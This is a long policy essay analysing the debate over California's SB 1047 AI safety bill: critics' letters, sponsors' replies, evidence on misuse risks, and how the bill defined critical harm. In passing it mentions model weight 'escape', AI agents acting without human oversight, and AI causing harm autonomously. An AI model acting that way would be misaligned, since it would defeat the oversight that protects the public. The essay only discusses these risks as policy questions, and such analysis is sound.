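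As its creators acknowledged, the framework doesn't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. They also set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios." The framework is therefore of little use in assessing the bill's clause on autonomous conduct.

Academics who supported the bill pointed out that its exclusion for information available elsewhere was a rough test of marginal risk. The evaluations the bill required would also have produced some of the missing evidence. Kapoor and colleagues preferred to fund research independent of developers, and to consider further intervention once that research had shown the added risk to be significant. The bill's academic supporters also wanted evidence, but they explicitly rejected the idea that the science had to mature before the law could require evaluations. They thought developers should have to take precautions while researchers gathered the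 evidence.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. But they argued that governments have to set priorities, and that experts' estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable to help. This was a reason to ignore such estimates, which SB 1047 did not use.

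### A divided profession

Academics were divided over the bill. Students and faculty of the University of California said in an open letter that it tried to solve "questionably real problems" with unscientific methods. Context Fund counts 43 Californian academics among the letter's signatories, plus 21 from elsewhere and six people from industry. About 80 people, many of them doctoral students, signed a separate letter from academics supporting the bill, and they acknowledged that they disagreed about which risks were most worrying.

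Prominent academics at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed about the bill. Ion Stoica said it would make the world more dangerous, and Ben Recht saw no need for it, while Stuart Russell, Bin Yu and Hany Farid signed the letter in favour. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill* that Hinton and Bengio backed the bill and, together with Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, called it the "bare minimum". Neither side could claim to speak for the field, and counting signatures would not have settled whether the harms were real.

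The three best-known critics also had commercial interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which opposed the bill. Ng ran a venture fund and sat on Amazon's board. Li had co-founded World Labs, a startup that had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024).

### What the critics said later

After the veto, Ng held to his position in his letter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He called for regulation based on "science, not science-fiction" and accused some people of using stories about superintelligence to advance their agendas. He also asked for more research on AI's risks and more transparency about models, so even he did not think the existing evidence was enough.

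LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun*, a profile updated in February 2026, still describes him as one of the most prominent sceptics of existential risk from AI and puts his estimate of the chance of extinction at about zero. It also says he has tended to underestimate what language models would soon be able to do. That judgment comes from an AI-generated summary and deserves little weight by itself, but he based his case against the bill on this kind of forecast.

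Li now supports outside checks more than she did, or at least stresses them more. She co-led the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. In September 2026 she told Bloomberg that companies' own safety assessments could not replace broader standards, and that independent and public bodies should help set the benchmarks, according to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *李飞飞谈AI安全* (2026). SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits but let each developer write its own safety protocol, so on this point her position is arguably stricter than the bill she opposed. She also said that any existential risk from AI would depend on how people chose to develop, govern and use it. A week after she spoke, the chipmaker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, according to 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026).

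Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer ordinary regulation but have developed their argument for it. By 2025 they were calling AI a "normal technology". *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) summarises their view as a call to strengthen existing rules and agencies instead of adopting drastic new policies. In May 2026 they published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* with Columbia University's Knight Institute (listed under Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In that essay they argue for resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse. Their focus has shifted from whether anyone has shown an added risk to how governments should respond to one.

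They give three criteria for an "extraordinary" intervention, quoted by the education researcher Stephen Downes, who disagrees with their argument. Such an intervention restricts people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, limits the freedom of those not directly responsible, and bypasses normal government processes. SB 1047 clearly met the first criterion. It partly met the second, since developers would have had duties concerning other people's crimes, though only a duty of reasonable care. It did not meet the third, because it went through the normal legislative process.

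In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI, and that experts often fill the gap with guesses. But he argues that policymakers can use other tools for handling uncertainty, so they need not choose between trusting those guesses and ignoring the risk.

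## The letters from California's congressional Democrats

In August 2024, eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill a day later. They belonged to Wiener's own party, and most of them said they wanted laws on AI, so he could not easily dismiss them as investors protecting their holdings or as conservatives who disliked regulation.

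Members of Congress seldom comment on bills in their state legislature. Grande (2024), in *House Rep. Wants Calif. To Pump Brakes On AI Safety Bill*, called the first letter a "rare step", and the eight members called theirs "somewhat unusual for us", according to GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The law firm Covington & Burling also lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, among those who publicly called for a veto.

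### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. On 7 August she wrote to Wiener that his bill was heavily skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. The committee's Democrats published her letter.

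Lofgren's argument went beyond extinction. She also wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, and cited the paper on marginal risk by Kapoor and his co-authors. That paper found gaps in the evidence but did not show that the danger was absent. She also cited a July 2024 federal report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended monitoring them. The report supported her worry about rules that would discourage companies from publishing their weights. But a government needs information to monitor models, and SB 1047 would have provided some.

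Wiener replied on 11 August that the bill addressed "severe and very tangible risks", such as models that help someone create a new pathogen or shut down the electric grid or the banks. "Terminator" risks, he wrote, were "not the focus of this legislation", whatever people thought about them. He accurately called the harms the bill addressed catastrophic but not necessarily existential.

This was a better answer to Lofgren's phrase than to her complaint about evidence. An engineered epidemic would be very tangible, but someone could still have poor grounds for predicting one. Wiener offered some grounds. He quoted an expert who had tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons and thought such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon.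 OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified CBRN weapons as a potential threat from their own models. These informed judgements and forecasts gave a legislator good reason to take the risk seriously. But none measured how much a model would help an attacker, so they did not refute Lofgren's claim that there was little scientific evidence.

Wiener had a stronger case on what the bill would do. Lofgren shared Li's fear of a "kill switch", but Wiener pointed out that the bill did not require a developer to shut down copies outside its possession. A startup that rented access to a model on the developer's own computers would depend on the developer with or without the bill.

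They also disagreed about whether companies would leave. Lofgren feared that companies would withhold products from California or incorporate elsewhere. She gave the example of Meta, which had decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. This example supports her first fear. Wiener pointed out that incorporating elsewhere would not help companies, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. He said people had made the same prediction about California's privacy law and had been wrong. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, reports that he called it a "tired argument".

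### From existential risk to misuse

Ro Khanna, another Democrat from Silicon Valley, issued a statement that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* dates to 13 August in a footnote. He agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation but thought the bill would be ineffective and punish entrepreneurs and small businesses. Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reproduces the main text, in which Khanna asked for clear labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules and serious antitrust provisions.

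Khanna did not discuss the harms the bill was meant to prevent, even to call them hypothetical, and his three proposals would do little to stop a company from releasing a model that could help someone make nerve gas. He also did not explain how a bill with a $100 million threshold would punish small businesses. The best explanation is probably the one other critics gave, that small companies rely on models published by large ones and would suffer if the large ones stopped publishing.

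Two days later, Lofgren and Khanna wrote to Newsom with Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They said the bill was skewed towards "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. Lofgren had not mentioned extreme misuse in her first letter. The eight members expected "very little public safety benefit" from the bill and preferred some of the more than 30 other AI bills then before the Legislature, which they thought had a "firmer evidentiary basis", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

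The eight members also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what people do with their products, and doubted that developers could certify certain outcomes without invading users' privacy. The bill never required complete control, but the point about privacy is a good one. A company may have to scan the conversations of millions of other customers to catch one who is planning an epidemic, and SB 1047 would have given companies another reason to do it.

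They sent the letter on the day the Assembly appropriations committee approved the major amendments, so they were criticising a version that was about to change.

In a statement on 16 August, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*. She described Congress's work on AI, referred to Lofgren's concerns and recommended Li's views to those seeking a better path. She added political weight to the opposition but no new evidence, because she did not discuss biological weapons, cyberattacks or any other harm the bill covered. Later that month, after Politico suggested that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress, she told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

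On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the State Assembly, acknowledging "great improvements" in the amended bill but still asking the Legislature to reject it. They attached a memo on the amendments by the Science Committee's Democratic staff, and wrote that consulting those staff had helped convince them that even the amended bill would be "adverse to the national interest". This time they left out existential risk and objected that the bill focused on "speculative misuse" when criminals were already using AI for scams and nonconsensual pornography. On the pornography, they cited a Reuters report of an FBI warning about the use of AI for sexual extortion and harassment.

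In twelve days the charge had widened from existential risk to misuse in general. Wiener's denial may have prompted the change, though neither Lofgren nor Eshoo said so. The new wording described the bill better, since much of the bill was about misuse. It was also a bolder claim, because many people who think human extinction far-fetched would not be surprised if a chatbot gave a terrorist useful advice on making a weapon. Wiener could no longer answer the charge by pointing to his bill's text; he needed evidence of what models could do.

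Sunny Gandhi, a vice president at Encode Justice, replied to Pelosi and the eight members in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. He wrote that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical". He said that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, and that researchers had turned GPT-4, an OpenAI model, into a system that could carry out rudimentary attacks on websites. His claim about critical harms was wrong if taken literally, because no model had yet caused one. But his examples concerned what models could do, which was what the bill required developers to test. If the examples were sound, calling the misuse speculative was misleading.

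Gandhi also cited a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill. The poll was a reason for the governor to hesitate before vetoing the bill, but voters' opinions are not evidence about what someone can learn from a model.

### Whether anyone could test for the harms

Lofgren's most practical argument was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She wrote that developers had no standard evaluations to tell them whether a model could cause a critical harm. Yet she said the bill would hold them liable based on guidance that did not exist, whether from industry or from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.

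Gandhi replied that the bill did not require companies to follow NIST's guidance, and that NIST had published some in July anyway. Wiener was more careful, conceding that NIST had issued only a detailed draft. He took the draft as proof that standards were coming, and argued that a law that referred to them could improve as they did. Lofgren was therefore right that no finished standard existed, though she was wrong if she meant that developers had no guidance.

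Both men added that the largest developers had already promised the White House that they would do this kind of testing, and Wiener mentioned similar promises companies had made in Seoul. The promises show that the companies thought they could run the tests, but they could keep such a promise with tests that miss most of the danger.

Courts can judge reasonable care without written standards by asking what competent people in the same line of work would have done. This is harder in a new field where such people disagree, so Lofgren's argument and a16z's similar complaint both have merit.

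Lofgren's claim that the tests were underdeveloped undermines her other argument, that the harms were hypothetical. If she was right about the tests, a developer would learn little from a reassuring result, and anyone who thinks the danger can't yet be measured should call it unknown. Calling it speculative, and giving that as a reason not to act, treats the lack of a measurement as evidence that the danger is low.

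Lofgren and Wiener also disagreed on the separate question of what a legislature should do about an unknown danger. Lofgren wanted to put the bill aside for further study. Wiener answered that anyone who waits for completely clear standards will never pass a law, which was a little unfair, because she had not asked for complete clarity.

Poor tests are also a stronger objection to some parts of the bill than to others. To stop a company from releasing a model, someone has to judge that the remaining risk is unreasonable, and a bad test could keep a useful and harmless model off the market. A duty to publish a safety protocol depends less on good tests, because outsiders can read about a company's methods and point out weaknesses. Lofgren and Eshoo seem to have seen this difference, since they praised the amended bill's public reporting requirements, which they said would reveal more about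 frontier systems "and their true risks".

### What Bender told Congress

Lofgren and Eshoo claimed that the bill rested on poor evidence, citing testimony that the linguist Emily Bender gave to two House Science subcommittees in October 2023. They wrote that her testimony "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047".

Bender (2023), in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, called talk of existential risk "a deflection and a distraction". She described it as the idea that AI "might become sentient and turn on us", and wanted Congress to concentrate on harms that were already happening, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. But SB 1047 did not assume that a model could become sentient. A chatbot does not need feelings or intentions to explain to a customer how to grow a dangerous virus. Bender did not mention biological weapons or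 cyberattacks.

One part of Bender's testimony might still support Lofgren and Eshoo's argument. She described ChatGPT as a system that produces likely next words without any commitment to what they mean, and compared using it to using a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to questions. If models were that unreliable, they would be of little use to a would-be poisoner, who could easily kill himself by following a plausible but wrong instruction. But Bender was describing how language models work, and had not tested whether their answers on chemistry or biology were correct.

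Some of her recommendations were closer to Wiener's position than to that of the members who cited her. She wanted developers to disclose how their systems perform, and she wanted it to be clear which person or company is accountable for any harm a system's output causes. She did not say that it should always be the developer, but the eight members had objected to a bill that assigned some of that responsibility.

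### The mirage paper

Lofgren and Eshoo also cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. In a footnote, they wrote that it had "debunked" a report that found emergent capabilities and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. The footnote conflates two papers. The phrase about sparks comes from a paper by Microsoft researchers on GPT-4, while Schaeffer and his colleagues were mainly answering *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that some abilities appear only in larger models and that nobody could predict them from smaller ones.

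Schaeffer and his colleagues argued that the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the point with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
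| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column shows that the model improved steadily at arithmetic, though a researcher who looked only at the right-hand column might think it learned suddenly between the second row and the fourth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the same effect with real tests, in which sharp jumps in accuracy become smooth curves when researchers use a measure that gives credit for partial progress.

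This argument was about how abilities arrive, and the model in the last row can produce the number whether or not anyone was surprised by it. If Schaeffer and his colleagues were right, developers could predict dangerous abilities more easily by following the smooth measure in smaller models. That would make SB 1047's duties easier to carry out and weaken Lofgren's complaint that the science was not ready. It would also remove one reason for fearing large models that the bill's supporters sometimes relied on, namely that a dangerous skill might appear without warning.

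The strict measure may also be the one that matters for safety. A person making a nerve agent in ten steps ends up with nothing usable if he gets nine right and ruins the last. A modest improvement in a model's reliability at each step could turn his near-certain failure into a fair chance of success, as in the table.

"Debunked" was too strong in any case, because researchers still disagree. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that smoother measures remove some of the jumps but leave others.

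### Controlling the ingredients

The members also proposed controlling the physical tools people need to make CBRN weapons as an alternative. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted federal rules for this, and argued that SB 1047 would barely hinder anyone building such a weapon. If California stopped a developer from publishing a dangerous model, somebody could publish it in another state and Californians could download it.

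To make a biological weapon, a person needs not only instructions but also a pathogen or the DNA to build one, laboratory equipment and a way to spread the result. If he cannot buy the DNA, it matters much less where he got the instructions. Controls on materials work equally well whether he learned from a textbook, an American chatbot or a foreign model that no California law can reach. They also spare the many people who use AI for harmless purposes. This is one of the best arguments against the bill. It does not depend on the harms being speculative, and if anything it depends on the possibility that someone might try to make such a weapon.

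Congress was working on one such control. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by checking whether the requested sequence belongs to a dangerous organism. On 11 September 2024 the Science Committee considered the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which directed NIST to support best practices and technical standards for this screening, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* (2024). So the standards for controlling the ingredients were unfinished too. At the same meeting, the committee's chairman said that AI was changing how people synthesise these molecules and that this made screening harder, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*. If that is right, screening may need to be backed up by precautions at the companies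 that build the models.

The two approaches can work together. Suppose screening stops nine out of ten attempts to make a weapon, and safeguards in AI models stop half of the rest. Then one attempt in twenty gets through, instead of one in ten with screening alone. The safeguards would help less if the people clever enough to get past the screening were also good at getting past the safeguards.

Controls on materials would not stop a cyberattack on a power grid, because the attacker needs only a computer. They also would not stop an AI system from causing serious damage on its own, unless it needed controlled materials. Lofgren and Eshoo made the argument only about CBRN weapons, but they asked the Legislature to reject the whole bill.

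They were partly right about publication in other states. The bill would have applied to any developer that did business in California, so an American company could not have avoided it by publishing from Texas unless it gave up the California market. But a foreign developer with no business in the state could have published without complying.

### Leaving it to Congress

Lofgren and Eshoo thought the state should defer to the federal government. They wrote that they were not against state laws on principle and had defended California's privacy laws and clean-air rules when others in Congress tried to override them. But they argued that AI crosses state borders, and that only the federal government can negotiate with other countries about it. They also worried about losing the country's lead over China. Platformer agreed that one national law would be better than 50 state experiments, and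 suggested that Biden's executive order on AI gave some protection in the meantime.

Wiener and Gandhi answered that Congress had done almost nothing. Wiener wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, it had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". Gandhi added that Congress can override state laws whenever it wants, so California would take nothing away from it by going first. His point is hard to answer, because although a state law might make it politically harder for Congress to pass a weaker one, a federal law on the subject would override it.

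The federal bills that Lofgren supported that September were also much milder than SB 1047. The ones she described in her opening statement dealt mainly with research, education, standards and voluntary guidance. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### What the members supported, and what they did later

Lofgren supported two parts of SB 1047 from the start, the public computing cluster CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. She and Eshoo repeated this support in their letter to Rivas, though they noted that it was unclear who would pay for CalCompute. The whistleblower rules protected employees who warned of critical harm, so they apparently thought such warnings were worth hearing, even though they did not think the state should make companies guard against those harms.

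Other opponents used the members' letters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited both Lofgren and Khanna when it wrote to Newsom. On 27 August another coalition endorsed the eight members' arguments in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). Gandhi complained that the members were echoing industry's talking points, but by then industry was also borrowing from the members.

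Lofgren praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), repeating that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and that the matter should be handled at the federal level. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then asked Pelosi and the members who had wanted the veto to lead on a national policy, starting with the whistleblower protection they had said they liked (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

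The next year, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws. On 5 June 2025, California Democrats in the House objected in a letter (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They called it misguided to think that the United States would lose its lead in AI if states protected their citizens.

When the idea came back that November, Khanna, Bera and Pelosi signed a second letter against it. The signatories praised SB 53, the successor to SB 1047 that Newsom had signed in September, as a "common-sense framework" that protected the public without slowing innovation, according to the copy from Rep. Matsui's office. They complained that the federal government had yet to enact "or even seriously discuss" a comprehensive law on AI safety, and argued that states should be free to act when it did not.

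Khanna, Bera and Pelosi may not have changed their minds about SB 1047, since SB 53 is a milder law and they had not signed the letter to Rivas in which Lofgren and Eshoo asked the state to defer to Congress. But Gandhi had made much the same argument about federal inaction against them in August 2024, and Congress had done no more by then than it had by November 2025.

Of the other 2024 signatories, Eshoo and Cárdenas left Congress in January 2025. Lofgren, Peters, Barragán and Correa were still members but did not sign the November letter. That is weak evidence of what they thought about SB 53, since members of Congress might not sign a letter for many reasons, including not having seen it.

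## How the sponsors defined catastrophe as casualties and infrastructure damage

The members of Congress described the bill's subject in broad terms, first as existential risk and later as speculative misuse. Wiener and the sponsors usually answered by pointing to the bill's list of critical harms. Developers would have used this list to decide what to test for, and courts would have used it to decide what counted as a critical harm. But some supporters kept describing the bill as a defence against human extinction, so opponents could cite them when they made the same connection.

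### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The definition had three main versions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the first hearing, gives the 20 March text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition in June, and the Legislature changed it again in August. The table leaves out the clause on autonomous conduct.

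| | March | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model contributes | Someone could use it to enable a harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model | It causes or enables the harm | It causes or materially enables the harm |
| CBRN weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | At least $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | The same, but the model must carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it |
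| Catch-all | Comparably severe threats to public safety and security | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Other grave harms of comparable severity |
| Information available elsewhere | No separate rule | Does not count if it is publicly accessible | Does not count if an ordinary person could reasonably get it from a source other than a covered model |

The privacy committee's staff dropped "hazardous capability" because they wanted the bill to use a single term. The bill had used "hazardous capability" and "critical harm" interchangeably, and defined the second by pointing to the first. The change made little difference to what developers had to do, since they still had to judge in advance what their models might enable.

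The staff's reasons for dropping the words "significantly more difficult" included a hypothetical robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Its maker could argue that the bill didn't cover the harm because he could have stabbed people just as easily himself. Wiener and the sponsors explained that they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The June text therefore dropped the comparison and excluded publicly accessible information instead.

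The staff admitted that this solution was imperfect. It would give AI developers some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not account for the possibility that the information was only online because another advanced AI had produced it. The final text partly dealt with the second problem by requiring a source other than a covered model. It also narrowed the exclusion to information an ordinary person could reasonably get, so a manual that only engineers at a power company could obtain would not have qualified.

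The final text left unclear whether a plan assembled from public facts counted as public information. A model could collect forty public facts about a nerve agent, correct the mistakes in them and arrange them into a plan that works. Under the March text, the state could have argued that the weapon would be much harder to make without the model. Under the final text, the developer could reply that all forty facts were public, and the state would have to argue that the plan itself was not. This is a serious gap, because collecting and correcting scattered information is a large part of what a chatbot offers beyond a search engine.

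The cyber clause originally defined harm only by monetary damage. An attack that blacked out a city during a heatwave and killed hundreds of people, but caused only $40 million in damage, would have had to qualify under the catch-all. The June text added mass casualties. In August the Legislature narrowed the clause to attacks that the model conducted or gave precise instructions for.

The $500 million figure stayed the same throughout, although it would have risen with inflation from 2026. Neither committee's analysis explains why that figure was chosen. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, supported the bill but wanted the threshold removed. In comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted, it called the figure "remarkably high" and said that developers would struggle to assess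 it in early testing. That difficulty is real, because a developer can test whether a model is able to break into a copy of a power company's control system, but not whether a real attack would cost $300 million or $600 million.

The institute also wanted the CBRN clause to cover property damage, but the Legislature did not agree to that either. A radioactive device that made a port unusable for years without killing anyone could have qualified only under the catch-all.

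The complaint that the bill was open-ended best fits its catch-all clause, which named no type of weapon or attack. A developer could not know in advance everything the clause might cover. Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, so the clause probably would not have covered much beyond disasters of a similar kind and size. But it could have included a collapse of the banking system, and it did not rule out harms as large as extinction.

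### A power cut under the final text

Suppose an extortionist with modest computing skills asks a chatbot how to get into the control systems of a regional power grid operator in California. The chatbot writes working attack code and explains each step. Two million homes and businesses lose power for three days. To show that this was a critical harm under the cyber clause of the bill's final text, the state would have to establish six things.

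1. The chatbot ran on a covered model or on a version derived from one. Accounts of the training run and its cost would probably settle this.
2. The grid was critical infrastructure, meaning that its loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. A regional grid in the state easily qualifies. A blackout confined to Texas might not.
3. The attack caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. With two million customers, the average loss would have to be $250. The bill defined neither "mass casualties" nor "damage", so lawyers could argue about whether a shop's lost sales counted or only things like burnt-out transformers.
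4. The model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Working code with a step-by-step explanation probably meets this test, while a general account of how power companies protect their networks does not.
5. The model caused or materially enabled the harm. It would not have done so if the extortionist had already broken in and only wanted help with the grammar of his ransom note. If he had connected the model to a hacking program, the model would need to have contributed materially to what the program could do.
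6. An ordinary person could not reasonably have found the same information without a covered model. The developer's experts would search for the code on public websites. This exclusion would be less useful to the developer if the model had carried out the attack itself, because it applies only to information that a model outputs.

Even then, the developer would be liable only if the state also showed that the developer had broken one of its duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care over safeguards. A court would consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risk. A developer that had tested the model thoroughly and blocked such requests as well as its competitors did might well win the case despite the blackout.

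The state could also win if the damage fell short of $500 million. If the developer released its model knowing that it posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, and the extortionist's attack did only $50 million of damage, that would not be a critical harm under the cyber clause. But the developer would still have broken the rule against releasing such a model, and the penalty clause required only that the violation had harmed a person or property.

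Defining catastrophe as casualties and infrastructure damage supports the sponsors' claim that the bill dealt with tangible harms. Lawyers could argue the whole case with chat logs, repair bills and engineers' testimony, and no judge would have to estimate the chance of human extinction. But the court would still have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable when the developer released the model, and a precise description of a blackout would not establish how likely it had been.

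### What Wiener and his allies called it

Senator Scott Wiener's language was mostly consistent. His statement for the Assembly committee began with advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and clean power, then asked for "responsible, appropriate guardrails". He told the Senate committee that developers should take precautions against serious risks to public safety and national security. After the veto, his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, described the bill as protection against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, chemical, nuclear and biological weapons, and "automated crime".

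He also distanced himself from people who expect AI to destroy humanity. "I'm not a doomer in any respect," he told the journalist Kelsey Piper in July 2024. He complained that some opponents called the risks science fiction and then said they couldn't possibly accept liability if the catastrophes happened. A company can consistently hold both positions, since it may worry about lawsuits over a disaster it thinks will never happen, but it would have less reason to worry if it were sure the disaster was impossible.

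Wiener used grander language at least once, when he wrote in the release about the veto that AI companies were making decisions that affected "the future of the planet". The phrase probably doesn't refer to extinction, but it describes something much larger than a power cut.

The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm was one of the three sponsors, was much more closely associated with warnings about extinction. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by Hinton and Bengio among others, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center quoted the statement in its letter supporting SB 1047, which the Senate committee's staff reproduced. It also warned in the letter of a financial meltdown and of AI agents that could take hundreds of actions without human oversight.

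By summer the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was describing the bill in terms closer to Wiener's. He told Bloomberg that it focused on national security, particularly protecting critical infrastructure (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). In a release at the time of the veto, Nathan Calvin of the center's advocacy arm spoke of "catastrophic threats to society", and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice mentioned the financial system, the power grid and biological weapons.

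The staff of the two legislative committees used the strongest language. In April the Senate staff wrote that regulation was especially urgent because of the "existential risks" that many people believed AI posed. The 2023 statement, which they used to answer the Chamber of Progress, was a poor match for the bill. A warning about the end of humanity was unlikely to persuade the Chamber if it doubted that a chatbot could help someone attack a power grid.

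The Assembly staff went further in June, when they recommended the bill as a safeguard against loss of control and extinction. They took that danger from the employees' open letter but left out inequality and misinformation, which the letter also listed. Elsewhere in the same summary, their description was much closer to the bill's text. They called the bill a set of basic risk assessments and said it would ban a model's use only in extreme cases involving "mass casualties or massive economic damages".

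### An existential-risk bill in other words?

Critics could reasonably conclude from all this that SB 1047 was an existential-risk bill whose authors had learned to present it as a bill about harms such as damage to power grids. They could also cite supporters such as the blog Astral Codex Ten, which drew on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill and summarised it as an attempt to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". Pirate Wires was hostile to the bill, but its article *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* agreed about where much of the support came from. It called Hendrycks the bill's "intellectual driving force" and placed his center among groups led by "doomers". Goldman adds that the center received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk from AI very seriously.

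Some of the drafting also fits this reading. A developer's safety protocol had to address the possibility that someone could use its model to create another dangerous model, and the bill's list of safety incidents included the "escape" of a model's weights. People worried only about criminals misusing chatbots would probably not have thought to include both provisions.

The sponsors gave a different account. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reports that Wiener, Teri Olle of Economic Security California and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, all told him they were far more focused on catastrophic risks than on extinction. This is the closest the sponsors came to explaining their language. They had an obvious interest in saying this in August 2024, when opponents were calling the bill science fiction, but what is known about them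 partly supports their claim.

Olle's organisation came to the bill through its concern about the power of large technology companies, and Astral Codex Ten joked that it "isn't part of our conspiracy". According to that blog, a deal combined the organisation's proposal for a public computing cluster with what the safety campaigners wanted. The Future of Life Institute wanted the bill to cover harms smaller than $500 million. This suggests that it did not care only about extinction, though it may have hoped that rules about smaller harms would also catch the larger ones. Lovely reports that Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig wrote about attacks on infrastructure and dangerous weapons in their letter of support, although Hinton and Bengio had also signed the 2023 statement.

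The bill's wording cannot show which account of its supporters' motives is right, since one would expect Wiener to define catastrophe concretely whether he mainly feared blackouts or human extinction. A legislator concerned only with extinction would still have to write a law about smaller harms, because nobody would be left to enforce a law after extinction. He would also want developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, since a dangerous virus might kill a thousand people or a billion.

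The wording does settle what the bill would have required. A legislator certain that AI will never cause extinction would have voted on the same tests, audits and penalties as a colleague who thought extinction likely. Similarly, one city councillor may support a fire code that requires sprinklers because she fears the whole city will burn, and another because he fears a fire in one hotel. Even if the first councillor is wrong, the sprinklers may still be worth buying.

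Hendrycks's worry about extinction matters only in judging whether SB 1047's benefits justified its costs. If the bill was so expensive that only the chance of preventing extinction could justify it, people who didn't share his worry should have opposed it. An opponent could therefore fairly ask whether preventing blackouts and chemical attacks was enough to justify the costs. That question is more useful than whether Hendrycks worried about extinction, and it follows from how the sponsors described the bill.

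The sponsors also did not hide the connection. The Center for AI Safety cited the extinction statement in a letter to legislators, and both committees discussed the subject in public documents before most of the votes. Wiener's statement to Lofgren that "Terminator" risks were not the bill's focus was accurate about its text but not about all of its supporters.

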